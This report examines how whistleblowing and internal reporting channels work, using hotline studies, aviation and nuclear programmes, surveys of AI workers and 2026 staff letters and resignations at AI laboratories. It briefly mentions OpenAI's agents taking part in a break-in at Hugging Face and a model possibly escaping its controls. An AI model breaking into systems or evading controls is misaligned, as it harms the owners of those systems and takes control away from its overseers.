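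Companies whose staff reported more had fewer major lawsuits and paid less in government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the professors' summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the effect across just over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the reporting system, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses it more heavily than five in six others.

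| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Greater use of the hotline was not associated with more reports to regulators, so the study does not support the fear that a busy internal channel encourages staff to report concerns externally.

The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and what share of them staff report, so a rise in reports can be good news. If a retailer received four reports last year and nine this year, it may have more problems, or staff may be reporting a larger share of them.

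| | Problems | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| This year, if staff trust the channel more | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| This year, if the retailer has become worse | 90 | 10% | 9 |

The retailer can't tell from the nine reports which of the last two rows is true, but an independent audit would help. If the auditor finds ten problems and staff had already reported three of them, then staff report about 30 per cent of problems, and nine reports would mean about 30 problems in all. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and it fails if auditors and staff tend to notice the same obvious problems.

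Some executives nevertheless aim for no reports, according to NAVEX (2018). A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees the hotline exists.

Stubben and Welch found an association between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits, which doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. In the 2018 version, companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less, which fits this explanation. Stubben and Welch reply that serious problems would make reports and lawsuits rise together, but they found the opposite. That rules out serious problems as the common cause, but good management could still explain both results. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that learns of a problem early might fix it, or might only settle quietly with the person who complained. Since most of the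 reports were about personnel matters, the results may not apply to a report that a laboratory has skipped a cyberattack evaluation.

NAVEX also publishes yearly benchmarks, which companies use to judge whether their own numbers are unusual. The median for 2023 was 1.57 reports per 100 employees. Reporters were anonymous in 56 per cent of cases, and investigators at least partly confirmed 45 per cent of reports. An unconfirmed report may still be true, because the evidence may be missing or the investigation poor.

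### Most whistleblowers try the company first

Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for reporting financial misconduct had first raised it internally, according to AIWI's summary of the SEC's 2021 report. The SEC pays awards only when information leads to large penalties, so the figure leaves out people whose employer solved the problem and people who gave up.

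*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studied a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries. A lower share, half, made their first report inside the organisation, and more than 80 per cent made their last one outside it. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Where the misconduct was ongoing and its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years.

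These cases probably overstate how badly internal reporting goes, because lists of famous whistleblowers leave out cases where an engineer reports a fault and the company fixes it a week later. The sample does show that people whose cases reach the newspapers have often already given their employer a chance to act.

### Aviation and nuclear power

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation is a good test of who should receive reports. The FAA first tried to run such a programme itself in 1975, but pilots and controllers were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over in 1976 and now receives about 100,000 reports a year. It sends pilots a stamped slip as proof that they reported, and publishes the accounts so that others can learn from them.

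Even with this immunity, the FAA can record a violation. It does not waive the penalty for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or for pilots it has found guilty of another violation in the previous five years. These limits address the concern that a confidential system would protect reckless people.

The number of reports shows that pilots use the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented. Its effect is hard to separate from improvements in aircraft, training and air traffic control over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report.

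The design would suit some reports at an AI company better than others. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude gains protection by reporting herself, and an engineer at the retailer who loaded last month's catalogue by mistake could benefit in the same way. The tester needs protection from the manager she is reporting, but she doesn't need immunity because she has broken no rule.

Nuclear power plants have more experience than AI companies with staff who raise concerns. Most American plants run an employee concerns programme, which lets workers report a danger to someone outside their chain of command. Workers can also go straight to the resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At Millstone in Connecticut, the engineer George Galatis spent years objecting to how the plant handled its spent fuel. In 1996, with all three reactors shut down, the NRC ordered the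 owner to improve its treatment of employees who raised concerns and to have an independent firm check its progress. The first reactor did not restart until 1998.

Millstone shows that a regulator can treat the suppression of concerns as a safety problem in its own right. But having a programme for raising concerns doesn't guarantee that staff will use it. In 2016 the NRC warned the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee that some reactor operators did not feel free to raise concerns, even though the plant had an employee concerns programme. The NRC learned this by talking to operators, and no AI regulator yet routinely talks to staff in this way.

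### What is known about AI staff

AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of the leading AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system. One insider expected using it to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no percentages, and the people who agreed to be interviewed may be unusually worried. AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University that asks staff at six laboratories what stops them from speaking up, and plans to publish a report on the results.

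*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much-quoted figure from a survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Some 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing shares. The headline refers to safety, but the question also covered concerns about a product's abilities and accuracy, so someone who did not correct a sales colleague's exaggeration would count. "AI workers" is also a far wider group than the people who test models at the leading laboratories.

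In *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), 115 software engineers described ethical concerns about their work, and 21 of them gave longer interviews. The engineers volunteered because they had such concerns, so the study can't show how common these are. Its most useful finding is that what happened to a concern depended on how much of the company's business it called into question.

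| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Wrong data in software for simulating construction cranes | The company investigated and found the error |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could deny people flood insurance | The client refused a fix, a manager threatened to dismiss the engineer, and he resigned |
| A product | Finding customers likely to take on debts they could not sustain | No change to the code could have met the objection |
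| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

A good channel would help most with the cases in the first two rows. In the crane case, the company already wanted accurate software, and recent accidents had made everyone nervous. The insurance problem had a technical solution too, but the engineer had nowhere to take it beyond the client and his manager. An independent investigator might have helped him. No investigator could have resolved the objection to payday lending, because no facts were in dispute.

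Engineers with a strong position sometimes succeeded by refusing to do the work. One told a manager that he would not install a rushed update to hospital software, and the company reconsidered it. Others resigned and their employers replaced them, though at least one client cancelled a project after the engineer left. Several described anxiety or depression. Money worries or a visa made it harder to object.

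More recent work has reached similar conclusions. Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers for a study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). The engineers could name the risks and the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority or time to introduce those safeguards. Training them to recognise problems would do little to help. Many developers also go along with work they may later regret. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 developers in which 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. More than half had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. Survey answers about what people would do are only a rough guide to what they do at work.

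### What AI staff did in 2026

In February, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they feared that the Pentagon would play the companies off against each other while staff at each did not know where the others stood.

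A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that it asks the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures by early August. thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count from the first evening, along with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

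| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares of staff who signed are a poor measure of opinion. LinkedIn's staff numbers are approximate and include people in sales and other departments, and an employee who did not sign may have disagreed, been too busy or feared the consequences. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had itself called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause development, so signing was probably easiest there. Anthropic may also attract people who worry more about AI.

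Some employees left. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate, quit Anthropic because he thought AI threatened humanity. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, probably Coxon. David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, most recently on safety, published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, two days after the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken" and wanted AI companies to be as careful as nuclear power plants.

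*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Two dozen sources are enough to show that employees disagree, but not to estimate what share of several thousand employees take each side.

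### Failed channels or disagreement about policy

Staff sometimes protest publicly for reasons other than the failure of internal channels. The signers of the July letter included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Neither man needed a hotline to reach his company's leaders. The signers wanted something from the government that no single company could provide, since a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind. The February letter was also about policy, and staff at one company could learn from it what their counterparts at another thought, which they couldn't learn from an internal channel.

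Only part of Robinson's case can be investigated. He wrote that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry, and an investigator could check that claim against a company's records. But whether an AI company should be as strict as a nuclear plant is a judgement about acceptable risk. Whether a channel failed him depends on whether he had reported particular failures and what OpenAI did next. The November accounts can also be investigated only in part. An auditor could test whether a model escapes its controls, but executives, directors and perhaps governments would decide whether to stop training.

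Stronger evidence of failed channels comes from people who took specific, checkable complaints to the press. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists, including an April 2025 claim that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. An investigator with access to the test records could have settled that complaint quickly. AIWI concludes that in every case the internal channel was missing, inadequate or part of the problem. However, AIWI chose the cases and did not ask the companies for their side, so its conclusion is more an allegation worth investigating than a measured failure rate.

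The same collection includes six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies. All had tried internal channels first, and in every case the company later changed something. AIWI selected prominent cases, so they are weak evidence of the average employee's chances of success.

Staff who disagree with a policy may still accept it if executives explain it and answer their objections. If they get no response, they may reasonably conclude that only public pressure works. A company could reduce this problem by letting staff send written objections to the board and promising written answers, without treating the objections as reports of misconduct.

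### The figures companies do not publish

Outsiders could judge the channels better if AI companies published how staff use them. None of the leading companies had done so by January 2026, and OpenAI had not committed to doing so as of December 2025, according to Transformer. AIWI suggests publishing the number and outcomes of reports, as well as how many people who made reports appealed, how satisfied they were, and how many left the company afterwards. By comparison, 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

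At NAVEX's median rate, a company of Anthropic's size would receive about 87 reports a year. If the pattern matched other companies', most would concern personnel matters, and a reader who saw only the total could not tell whether 20 were about AI safety or none. The company would need to count safety reports separately and publish the share it confirmed, the median time to a decision, and how often a report delayed a launch or changed a safeguard.

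The number of reporters who leave is especially informative, but interpreting it requires several years of data. Suppose 15 per cent of a laboratory's staff leave each year, and 6 of the 20 people who reported a safety concern have left within a year. That is twice the expected number, yet chance would produce a result at least this high about 7 per cent of the time. If the pattern continued for three years, with 18 departures among 60 reporters, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Retaliation still might not be the cause, since people unhappy with a company's safety work may be more likely both to report a concern and to leave. Exit interviews by someone outside the company could help distinguish between these two explanations.

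When there are few reports, publishing the figures can reveal who was involved. A laboratory could therefore publish yearly totals in broad categories and let an outside auditor check the details. The retailer, with perhaps two reports a year, should give its figures only to the directors and the ombudsperson.
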